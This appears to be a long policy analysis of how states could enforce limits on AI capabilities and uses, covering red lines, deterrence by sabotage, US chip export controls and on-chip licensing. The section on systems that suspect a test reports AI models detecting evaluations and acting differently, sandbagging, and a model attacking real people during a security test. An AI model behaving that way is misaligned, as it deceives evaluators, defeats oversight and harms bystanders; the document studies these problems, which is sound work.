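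Adding more test tasks does not reduce other errors. A system that solves a task certainly has the ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. Inspectors also have to think of the dangerous task in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a nuclear system fails, whereas frontier AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Their comparison is with methods from reactor safety, so it is little evidence of how easily inspectors can recognise a secret weapons programme.

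Some AI companies set their own capability thresholds. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for managing the most serious risks. These thresholds can change. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise its own thresholds as it learns more, but if a patron revised the thresholds it had set for a client, the client would have to wonder how long any bargain would last.

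### Exact tests and vague dangers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether governments should set red lines for it.

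Even supporters of red lines saw what the study calls a specification problem. A forecasting researcher at a non-profit said that a red line corresponds less closely to the danger as it becomes more concrete. The danger in this case is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Nobody can test for that directly, so a drafter has to substitute something measurable, such as a score on a set of machine-learning problems.

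The substitute can leave out abilities that matter. Fifteen of the participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. But it is much easier to grade whether a program runs than whether an idea was worth trying. A limit based on the ability to carry out ideas could forbid a useful programming assistant while allowing a system with excellent judgement about experiments. In Altman and Miller's terms, the drafter has made the line precise by making it incomplete.

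A looser definition has the opposite fault. The study's questions concerned AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". The earlier definition it adapted required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A 2025 programming assistant arguably met the study's definition but was far from meeting the earlier one. A patron and a client that signed an agreement with the looser wording could argue in good faith about whether the client was already in breach on the day of signing.

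Participants also worried about timing. One said that drawing a line too early would hold back useful work, and drawing it too late would make it useless when people needed it. Another expected that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This fairly describes their appeal to a client, which can at least tell whether it is complying with a crude rule.

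Five participants said they would prefer transparency rules, such as requiring companies to report their progress in automating research, to fixed thresholds. A patron could enforce a duty to report more easily than a limit on AI capabilities, because a missing report is a discrete event, like a refused inspection, though a false report is harder to catch. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve AI that could speed up research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. A patron that tested only the products on sale in its client's country could therefore miss the systems it most wanted to know about.

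The sample was not random, and most people invited did not take part, so the counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The specification problem does not depend on the counts, because it comes from trying to measure a danger that nobody has yet observed.

### Systems that suspect a test

Even if the patron and client agree on a test and the client lets inspectors run it, the result may be misleading, because current AI systems often recognise that they are being tested.

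The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines new AI systems before their release. Drawing on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI system were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

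The 96 percent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, but it doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. A small experiment suggests that a closely related model does sometimes behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent (Fable 5.1). The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

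In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A patron would need that estimate to correct a test result, much as the Americans needed to know how much the rock in Kazakhstan differed from the rock in Nevada.

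Specialists with good access can disagree about what a test result means. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they examined, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A foreign government would usually have less access than either.

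Chinese models, like American ones, can detect safety tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that a laboratory called Neo Research had found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, added that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

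Most of this evidence concerns how a system behaves, whereas a capability limit concerns what it can do. A system's behavior can hide its capability if it does worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A client could also deliberately cause sandbagging by training its system to fail the inspectors' tasks. Inspectors who measure uranium enrichment don't face this problem, because a sample's enrichment doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

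Sandbagging makes a pass much less informative but has a smaller effect on a failure. Suppose a patron puts the chance that a client's system exceeds the limit at 30 percent. The patron's test catches nine in ten systems over the limit and wrongly flags one in twenty of the others. If the client's system passes, the patron's estimate falls to about 4 percent. Suppose instead that half of the systems the test would have caught deliberately underperform, so it catches only 45 percent of those over the limit. The patron's estimate after a pass is then 20 percent. A failure raises it to 79 percent, compared with 89 percent without sandbagging.

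So the patron can still act on a bad result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the system appears to think its surroundings are simulated. When they recreated the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. However, the patron loses the ability to clear an honest client, which makes it harder to assure that client that compliance will end the pressure.

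### Deterrence by sabotage

The main debate about enforcing capability limits between states concerns rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came too close to building one, for instance by covertly corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. If each side expected this, neither would try to build one. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. They thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

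Critics doubted that anyone would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrasted the proposal with nuclear deterrence, in which a missile launch is unmistakable and satellites can detect it early. They asked at what point China would respond if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. In a footnote, they extended the contrast to nonproliferation, writing that the building of a nuclear weapon is also a "quite clear and visible" line. The histories of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan suggest that this line is less clear than they claimed, but their point about AI doesn't depend on it.

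AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that made them far more productive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American rivals, and senior US officials said they were surprised. The article also predicts that progress will come in spurts, spread across many laboratories, and warns that spying on a rival's project is hard to tell apart from stealing it.

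According to MIRI, the argument that the threat of sabotage can force a rival to accept inspections is circular, because a state cannot make the threat convincingly unless it can already see what the rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage one another's projects.

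Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the proposal does contain a red line, the one Hendrycks had already suggested, at fully automated AI research. They distinguished this from research in which AI assists people, and wrote that disrupting it "would clearly be warranted". MIRI had warned that fully automated research might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

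Their more important reply is that deterrence does not need exact lines fixed in advance. They describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, and a precise red line is only one way to do that. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold. The law constrains people with words such as "reasonable", while tax law, which avoids such words, is in their view particularly fragile. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but argue that states could begin with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from a small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

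They also argue that poor visibility is not a fault of their proposal, because a race to superintelligence would tempt frightened states to attack on bad information with or without MAIM. MAIM adds communication, graduated steps and verification, which they say make such attacks less likely. As verification improved, states could enforce finer limits, set earlier and with more room for error.

The reply is right that a threat can work without a number attached, and Schelling thought the same about a state with a reputation for occasionally overreacting. But in the reply's example of a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, the attack would be obvious to everyone, so the ambiguity concerns only the size of a harm that both sides could see. And people can accept the word "reasonable" because a court hears the evidence and decides what it means, whereas two governments arguing over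 an AI project would have no such court.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which are probably its closest precedent. The precedent only partly supports them, because although the attacks on Iran did not depend on one agreed line, the ambiguous threat of attack had done little to restrain enrichment beforehand.

### From sabotage to withheld supply

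A patron that threatens to withhold protection or technology would face the same trouble with red lines and tests, because it also has to know what the client has done. Other parts of the debate change when one state depends on the other.

Withdrawal is much less dangerous than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data centre, because the United States might treat the attack as an act of war. A patron that stops a shipment has not attacked anything, and the client usually has no comparable way to retaliate. So the patron's threat is easier to believe, even if the evidence behind it is just as poor.

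A patron can also break MIRI's circle, because it can make inspections a condition of supply without first detecting a secret project. MIRI thought a rival could escape the circle only by making threats unrelated to dangerous AI, which it regarded as close to blackmail. A patron can withhold something the client has no right to expect on other terms, which may be enough to get a client that needs the patron's troops or chips to accept inspections.

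On the other hand, the stakes may be too high for any threat of loss to deter a government. MIRI distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which imposes losses greater than the project's value. Ending an alliance is punishment. In the inequality (p − q) × L > V, a government that believed superintelligence would make it secure forever might place the value of the project (V) above any loss its patron could impose (L). Cutting off chips is partly denial, so it can work even on a client that no punishment would deter, provided the client does not yet have the chips it needs. Few dependent states could probably attempt to build superintelligence alone, which keeps V lower for them than for China or the United States.

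A patron has more difficulty giving assurances when it is developing the same technology. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. An ally might trust the promise more, but it would still be giving up an ability that its patron was keeping. West Germany accepted a similar inequality in nuclear weapons, and in return received troops and a voice in NATO's nuclear planning.

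### Full automation as a possible step

If fully automated AI research differs in kind from assisted research, the target might become binary again. Horowitz and Kahn's view that AI gains value continuously would then hold only until research is fully automated.

Seventeen of the participants interviewed by Field and colleagues expected a gradual path in which AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project under their direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. One participant expected the change to be "much more gradual" than somebody trying this one day and getting it working. Another argued that there was a threshold, and that human time would stop limiting progress once a system could evaluate its own answers well enough.

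Both could be right, because a steady change in the amount of automation can produce a sudden change in speed. Suppose people do all the work in a research project at first, and AI then takes over a growing share, which it completes almost instantly. The project goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast when it does 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast when it does 99 percent.

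But research also involves waiting for experiments to run on computers, and automating the researchers does not shorten the wait. The table compares a project with no waiting to one in which experiments took 20 percent of the time before automation.

| Share of human work automated | Speed-up with no waiting | Speed-up if experiments took 20 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.7 times |
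| 90 percent | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100 percent | No fixed limit | 5 times |

In the last column, removing the last human researchers barely raises the speed, from 4.8 times to 5. The example is too simple, since better AI might also design experiments that need less computing. Still, it shows that the disagreement depends on how much computing limits research, and participants in 11 of the 25 interviews named compute as a possible constraint. A client with few chips would spend more of its time waiting, so full automation would bring it a smaller jump in speed. The patron that supplies the chips would have some influence over whether there is a jump at all.

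Even a real step in value would not be visible from outside. The same chips in the same building would draw about the same power whether people or AI systems chose the experiments. An inspector would have to learn who was making the decisions, and a company could always keep an employee to approve them. The *Beijing Consensus*, a statement from an international dialogue on AI safety that Field and colleagues quote, would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval". That approval can follow a week of study or a glance at the screen, so the rule is less binary than it sounds.

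*DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the frontier of automated AI development. Pace is a graded target. The letter is evidence of what the signatories thought achievable, but it leaves open whether a sharp threshold lies ahead.

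Full automation would therefore resemble the assembly of a secret bomb more than a nuclear test. It might change a state's position suddenly, and it has a name people recognise, but other governments could easily fail to notice it.

### Limits on use

A limit on use lets the client own a capable AI system but forbids certain uses of it. Such a limit doesn't require measuring the system's capability, and it can restore the salience that a capability limit lacks. Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines outright, and Jackson and colleagues describe these bans as treating some risks as intolerable at any level. A patron could similarly ban a particular use of AI outright, though it could hardly ban AI itself.

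Limits on AI uses are difficult to enforce because permitted and forbidden uses share the same equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* stresses that AI serves finance and health care as well as defence. Software that recognises lorries can count traffic or guide a missile, and a data centre that trains it for one purpose can train it for the other. With enrichment, the patron could at least watch the client's stock of enriched uranium grow before the client did anything irreversible. A forbidden use of AI involves no such build-up, so the client can comply for years and then break the limit in an afternoon, using a system its patron knew about and had allowed.

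Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, show how a simple prohibition becomes a matter of degree. Human control can range from choosing every target, to approving targets the weapon proposes, to having a chance to stop an attack before it happens. A ban that required a person to approve every attack would also have to specify how much thought the approval needs. An operator who approves 60 targets an hour has a minute for each, and one who approves 600 has six seconds, but in both cases the client can truthfully say that a person approved every strike.

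A breach would also be hard to prove. A software update can turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not, without changing its appearance. After an attack, everyone can see the damage, but the record of who or what chose the target usually belongs to the client. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the attack was autonomous and so forbidden, whereas a nuclear explosion is itself the forbidden act.

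Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. They disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones.

Until there is an agreed text, a patron has no common definition of a breach to cite. It could write its own into the terms on which it supplies weapons, just as Washington asked Taiwan and South Korea for more than the NPT required. But the United States would then be asking its clients to accept a binding rule that it has not accepted itself. It may also not want to ask, because a patron that expects to fight beside its client has a reason to want the client well armed. Washington relaxed its limits on South Korean missiles for that reason, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the adoption of AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength.

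A client's dependence helps the patron most when the client does not possess the AI system it uses. If a company in the patron's country runs the AI on its own computers and the client sends requests over the internet, the company can look for forbidden uses and refuse them one at a time. The patron then doesn't need to inspect the client or break with it. The client can avoid this control by running a model on its own machines. For weapons it would probably have to, because a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio has to carry its software on board.

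## Chip supply as a penalty that can be scaled

A company that runs a client's AI on its own computers can refuse one request and grant the next. A government that controls exports of AI chips can similarly withhold a tenth of a client's order, half of it or all of it. This is a serious objection to the view that threats based on dependence fail against graded targets. A patron that can match the penalty to the breach no longer has to choose between overreacting and doing nothing, as it did in the model of ten small steps.

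### Troops, aid and chips

The objection relies on a contrast between chips, which a patron can supply in larger or smaller amounts, and a guarantee of defence, which it either honours or does not. Although the promise to fight is hard to divide, patrons can divide most of what they give their allies. The United States brought 35,000 military personnel home from West Germany without ending the alliance, and Truman stopped de Gaulle's supplies while keeping France as an ally.

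Other countries interpret a partial cut in chips differently from a partial withdrawal of troops. If a patron withdraws a tenth of its troops, the client and its enemies will wonder whether the rest will soon leave too, so the client's fear of abandonment may grow by much more than a tenth. If the patron delivers a tenth fewer chips, the client has slightly less computing power, but its neighbours have no new reason to invade. Lanoszka prefers economic and technological leverage for the same reason.

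A patron can impose a small punishment if the penalty is divisible, but it must also be willing to do so. Money is as easy to divide as chips, yet Washington did not cut Pakistan's aid in steps when Pakistan enriched uranium.

### Stocks and deliveries

Truman's threat worked on an army that used up food and fuel every day. Chips keep working for years after the supplier stops selling them, so a cut in deliveries slows the growth of the client's computing power but doesn't immediately reduce it. The table shows how much less computing power a hypothetical client with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have after a year of reduced deliveries than it would have had otherwise.

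| Normal deliveries in a year | Cut of 10 percent | Cut of 50 percent | Complete cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.7 percent less | 8.3 percent less | 16.7 percent less |
| 50,000 | 3.3 percent less | 16.7 percent less | 33.3 percent less |
| 100,000 | 5 percent less | 25 percent less | 50 percent less |

The penalty hurts a client that is building quickly but has little effect on one that has nearly finished. It also comes too late to stop a client that already has enough chips for the forbidden project. At the rate in the MIRI draft, the client in the table could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days with its initial chips.

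### Performance limits for China

Most of Washington's experience of adjusting chip supply comes from its dealings with China, but its controls there have mainly aimed at denial, which means withholding chips however the buyer behaves. A government that wants to change the buyer's conduct has to make supply conditional, with a threat to withhold chips if the buyer doesn't comply and an assurance that it will supply them if the buyer does. Only conditional controls test whether dependence gives a patron leverage over a graded target.

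The controls began in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. A year later, BIS (2023) described their purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". The controls set no condition that China could meet to regain access to the chips. The episode therefore shows how well a patron can enforce a numerical limit, but leaves open whether threatening to enforce one would change a government's behaviour.

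BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation, and now calls this score total processing performance, or TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a performance score of at least 4,800 and a fast enough connection to other chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the minimum connection speed covered by the rule as 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company then designed the A800 for China, with the same processor and a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. Its later H800 scored more than three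 times the performance threshold but stayed outside the controls because its connection was also below the speed threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Mondaq reports that in October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and adopted performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. This stops a seller from supplying the same total performance through a larger number of small, dense chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

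The new limits had two bands. A chip fell in the upper band if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It fell in the lower band if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was about 1 percent too low to meet the first test for the lower band, and its density about 9 percent too low to meet the second. The limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

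In Altman and Miller's terms, these limits were arbitrary and incomplete. Each time, Nvidia found the quantity that BIS had not limited or the largest value it allowed. Nvidia is an American company, and it sold up to the limits openly and legally. A patron that punishes a client by restricting private sellers has to expect them to look for the most they can still sell.

### The quotas of 2025

The Biden administration tried a different approach in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, would have rationed chips by country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its three groups: eighteen close partners would have faced almost no restrictions, China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained cut off, and all other countries would have had quotas.

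| Allowance for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One country with the full increase for government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The chip counts match those in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same conversion for the country quotas. Small orders did not count against a country's quota.

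Part of the rule was meant to influence conduct. A government could raise its quota by up to 100 percent if it promised to protect the chips in ways that suited US national security. The White House said such agreements would align the country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company could earn a much larger allowance by meeting security standards. These were graded rewards for cooperation, and Washington could presumably have withdrawn some of them if cooperation lapsed.

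The rule also dealt with the problem of changing limits. BIS set the allowance for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. As the frontier advanced, the allowance would rise on a published schedule, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. Buyers would have known their limits through 2027, but BIS left later limits to an annual review.

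The quotas were never tested. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. O'Melveny reports industry complaints that the rule was suppressing innovation, closing off markets and hampering diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Governments in the middle group escaped the quotas without giving any assurances. A client government could reasonably conclude that it should wait for the next administration before giving assurances in exchange for a larger allowance.

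### Conditional sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls on China by moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the government raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds.

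An exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. It must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips. This last condition concerns conduct, but only a company's security practices. None of the conditions requires the Chinese government to limit its AI development, so the rule is better described as partial denial than as a bargain over restraint.

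Approvals did not always lead to deliveries. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but U.S. records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments to China by mid-November, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in its latest quarter. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy roughly 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

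A halt like this weakens a patron's assurance that a buyer who behaves well will keep receiving chips, because deliveries can stop even while the government still permits them.

### Chips in return for changed conduct

The Gulf states offer better evidence about conduct. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirements to much of the Middle East, including the United Arab Emirates. Two months later the chief executive of G42, the country's leading AI company, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to G42, with security and reporting requirements, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it had eased export controls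 for the Emirates.

G42 depended on American chips and changed its suppliers to keep getting them, which supports the idea that chip supply gives leverage. But the company also wanted American investment, and the demand was close to binary, since an inspector can tell whether a server came from Huawei. Nobody asked G42 to keep its AI below a certain level, and the record includes no small breach followed by a small cut in supply.

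The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes closer to that arrangement. It took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will consider "a range of consequences" for them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

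Those consequences can be light or heavy, and they target a government's conduct. The demand is graded too, because every country with a port will miss some smuggled chips. But BIS has not defined how much smuggling amounts to toleration, so a government that catches half of the smugglers can argue that it is doing its best. The rule is too new for anyone to know how governments will respond.

For China, the same rule extends denial to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other restricted countries. That is about 760 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days at the MIRI draft's rate. Outsiders would struggle to find a cluster of that size,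 so BIS relies on data centres and chip sellers to check their customers.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat therefore applies to chips already delivered, but it works only by putting future deliveries at risk.

It is uncertain whether Washington is ready to carry out any of these threats. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response in the same week as the president's planned visit.

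### Chips for Peace

None of these rules makes the supply of chips conditional on limiting dangerous AI, but *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes an arrangement that would. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology under international control. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the arrangement because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

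Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI within their borders to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise gain little, and keeping non-members from undercutting these rules. O'Keefe suggests that regulators begin by testing systems for dangerous capabilities before release, and that the arrangement not cover systems that lack such capabilities.

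An international organisation would set common standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors, officials from other member states, and the intelligence services of the most powerful members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the most advanced chips and AI software.

Expulsion, like other heavy penalties, is hard to use against small breaches. If a member's regulator did nine in ten of its safety tests properly, few governments would vote to expel that member, and it might reasonably expect to get away with eight in ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an equally all-or-nothing condition, under which states without certified AI regulation could not import any advanced chips. Certification has the same strength and weakness as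 in the Pressler Amendment. The patron does not have to prove a breach, but officials who want to keep a partner can go on certifying it.

The benefits O'Keefe proposes would be easier to adjust than membership. They include subsidised access to AI models, reserved capacity for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, and cash. A patron could reduce any of these slightly after a small lapse. O'Keefe warns that a client might break the agreement and keep chips or model files it had already received. That is a reason for the patron to keep the computers and share access to them, although the client would then depend on the patron more than it might like.

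O'Keefe also touches on assurance, expecting allies to want procedures that restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members. A client might trust a supply agreement more if Washington could not suspend it alone. The same procedures would also slow punishment, and some members might block it to protect their own sales.

O'Keefe acknowledges that the proposal leaves open questions, including whether governments can verify compliance at an acceptable cost. He thinks the arrangement would work best if private companies did most of the advanced development and governments regulated them in good faith. But governments may develop such systems themselves or go easy on their own leading companies, and a client is likely to be least willing to accept limits where it considers its security at stake.

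### Licences enforced on the chip

A patron could control chips it has already delivered by building the penalty into the hardware. Under one method, called offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, a small file that the licensing authority has signed with a secret key. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that operates it, checks the signature and counts the chip's operations. When the chip has used up the number its licence allows, it slows down or stops until it receives a new file. Someone can carry the file in by hand, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

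Koopmanschap and Barten found offline licensing in three of the eight proposals they compared, and switches to disable chips in four. They expect licensing to reduce the need for on-site inspectors.

With licences, the client would need the patron's continued approval to use the chips it already has. In the earlier table, a client with 100,000 chips and 50,000 more on order had 3.3 percent less computing power after a year in which the patron cut deliveries by a tenth than it would have had with full deliveries. If the patron instead renewed only nine-tenths of the licences, the client would lose 10 percent as soon as the old ones expired. A patron that learned of a forbidden training run could also refuse to renew the licences for the chips involved.

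The allowance, however, would limit how much a client computes but not what it computes. A government that lost a tenth of its licences could reduce its universities' computing and continue the forbidden project. Several of the proposals would therefore also restrict how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it harder to combine them for a large run. This restriction resembles the 2022 export rule, and DeepSeek's work with H800s suggests that good engineers can partly overcome it.

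Firmware controls also wouldn't work on many older chips, which lack the security features these controls depend on. O'Keefe adds that nobody yet knows how well on-chip mechanisms would resist a capable adversary. A client government would have the chips in its own buildings for years and could take apart any it was willing to lose.

The more effectively a patron can disable chips by withholding licences, the more its client has to trust it. A country that ran its banks and hospitals on licensed chips would give its patron a way to disrupt them over an unrelated quarrel. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. An ally might worry less than China did, but it would still want some protection. Year-long licences would give it time to negotiate, but the patron's penalty would take effect more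 slowly. The members of a supply agreement could also require several governments to approve any refusal of a licence.

### Ways around a cut

Smuggling weakens small penalties more than large ones. Suppose the client that normally buys 50,000 chips a year can smuggle in 5,000. A 10 percent cut then costs it only the smugglers' mark-up, while a complete cut still leaves it 45,000 chips short. To make a proportionate penalty hurt, the patron has to withhold more chips than the client can smuggle in, which pushes it back towards the heavy penalties it was trying to avoid. Small penalties also require the patron to detect a much larger share of breaches.

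Most recorded chip smuggling has supplied China. Horowitz and Kahn's AI Frontiers commentary cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips there as evidence that even tight controls leak. Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with weaker controls. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that companies with headquarters or parents in China need a licence wherever they are. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of such locations. A small client would probably have fewer front companies than China, but it would also need fewer chips.

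A client can also look for another supplier. Horowitz and Kahn expect the few firms that now dominate the chip supply chain to lose their lead eventually, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to catch up. They think controls can delay the spread of a technology but not prevent it permanently. They add that if openly available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. Gradual penalties may hasten the switch to another supplier, because a client that loses a tenth of its supply this year has been warned and can start adapting its software to Huawei's chips before it loses the rest.

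The patron's own companies bear part of the cost of withholding chips. How much they lose depends on the market, since a seller with a waiting list can sell the withheld chips to someone else. In January 2026 BIS was worried enough about shortages to require exporters to show that American customers would not have to wait. In a glut, the same cut would mean lost sales, and the companies would press the government to end it. Nvidia's first chair, Harvey Jones, has acknowledged that national security is making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

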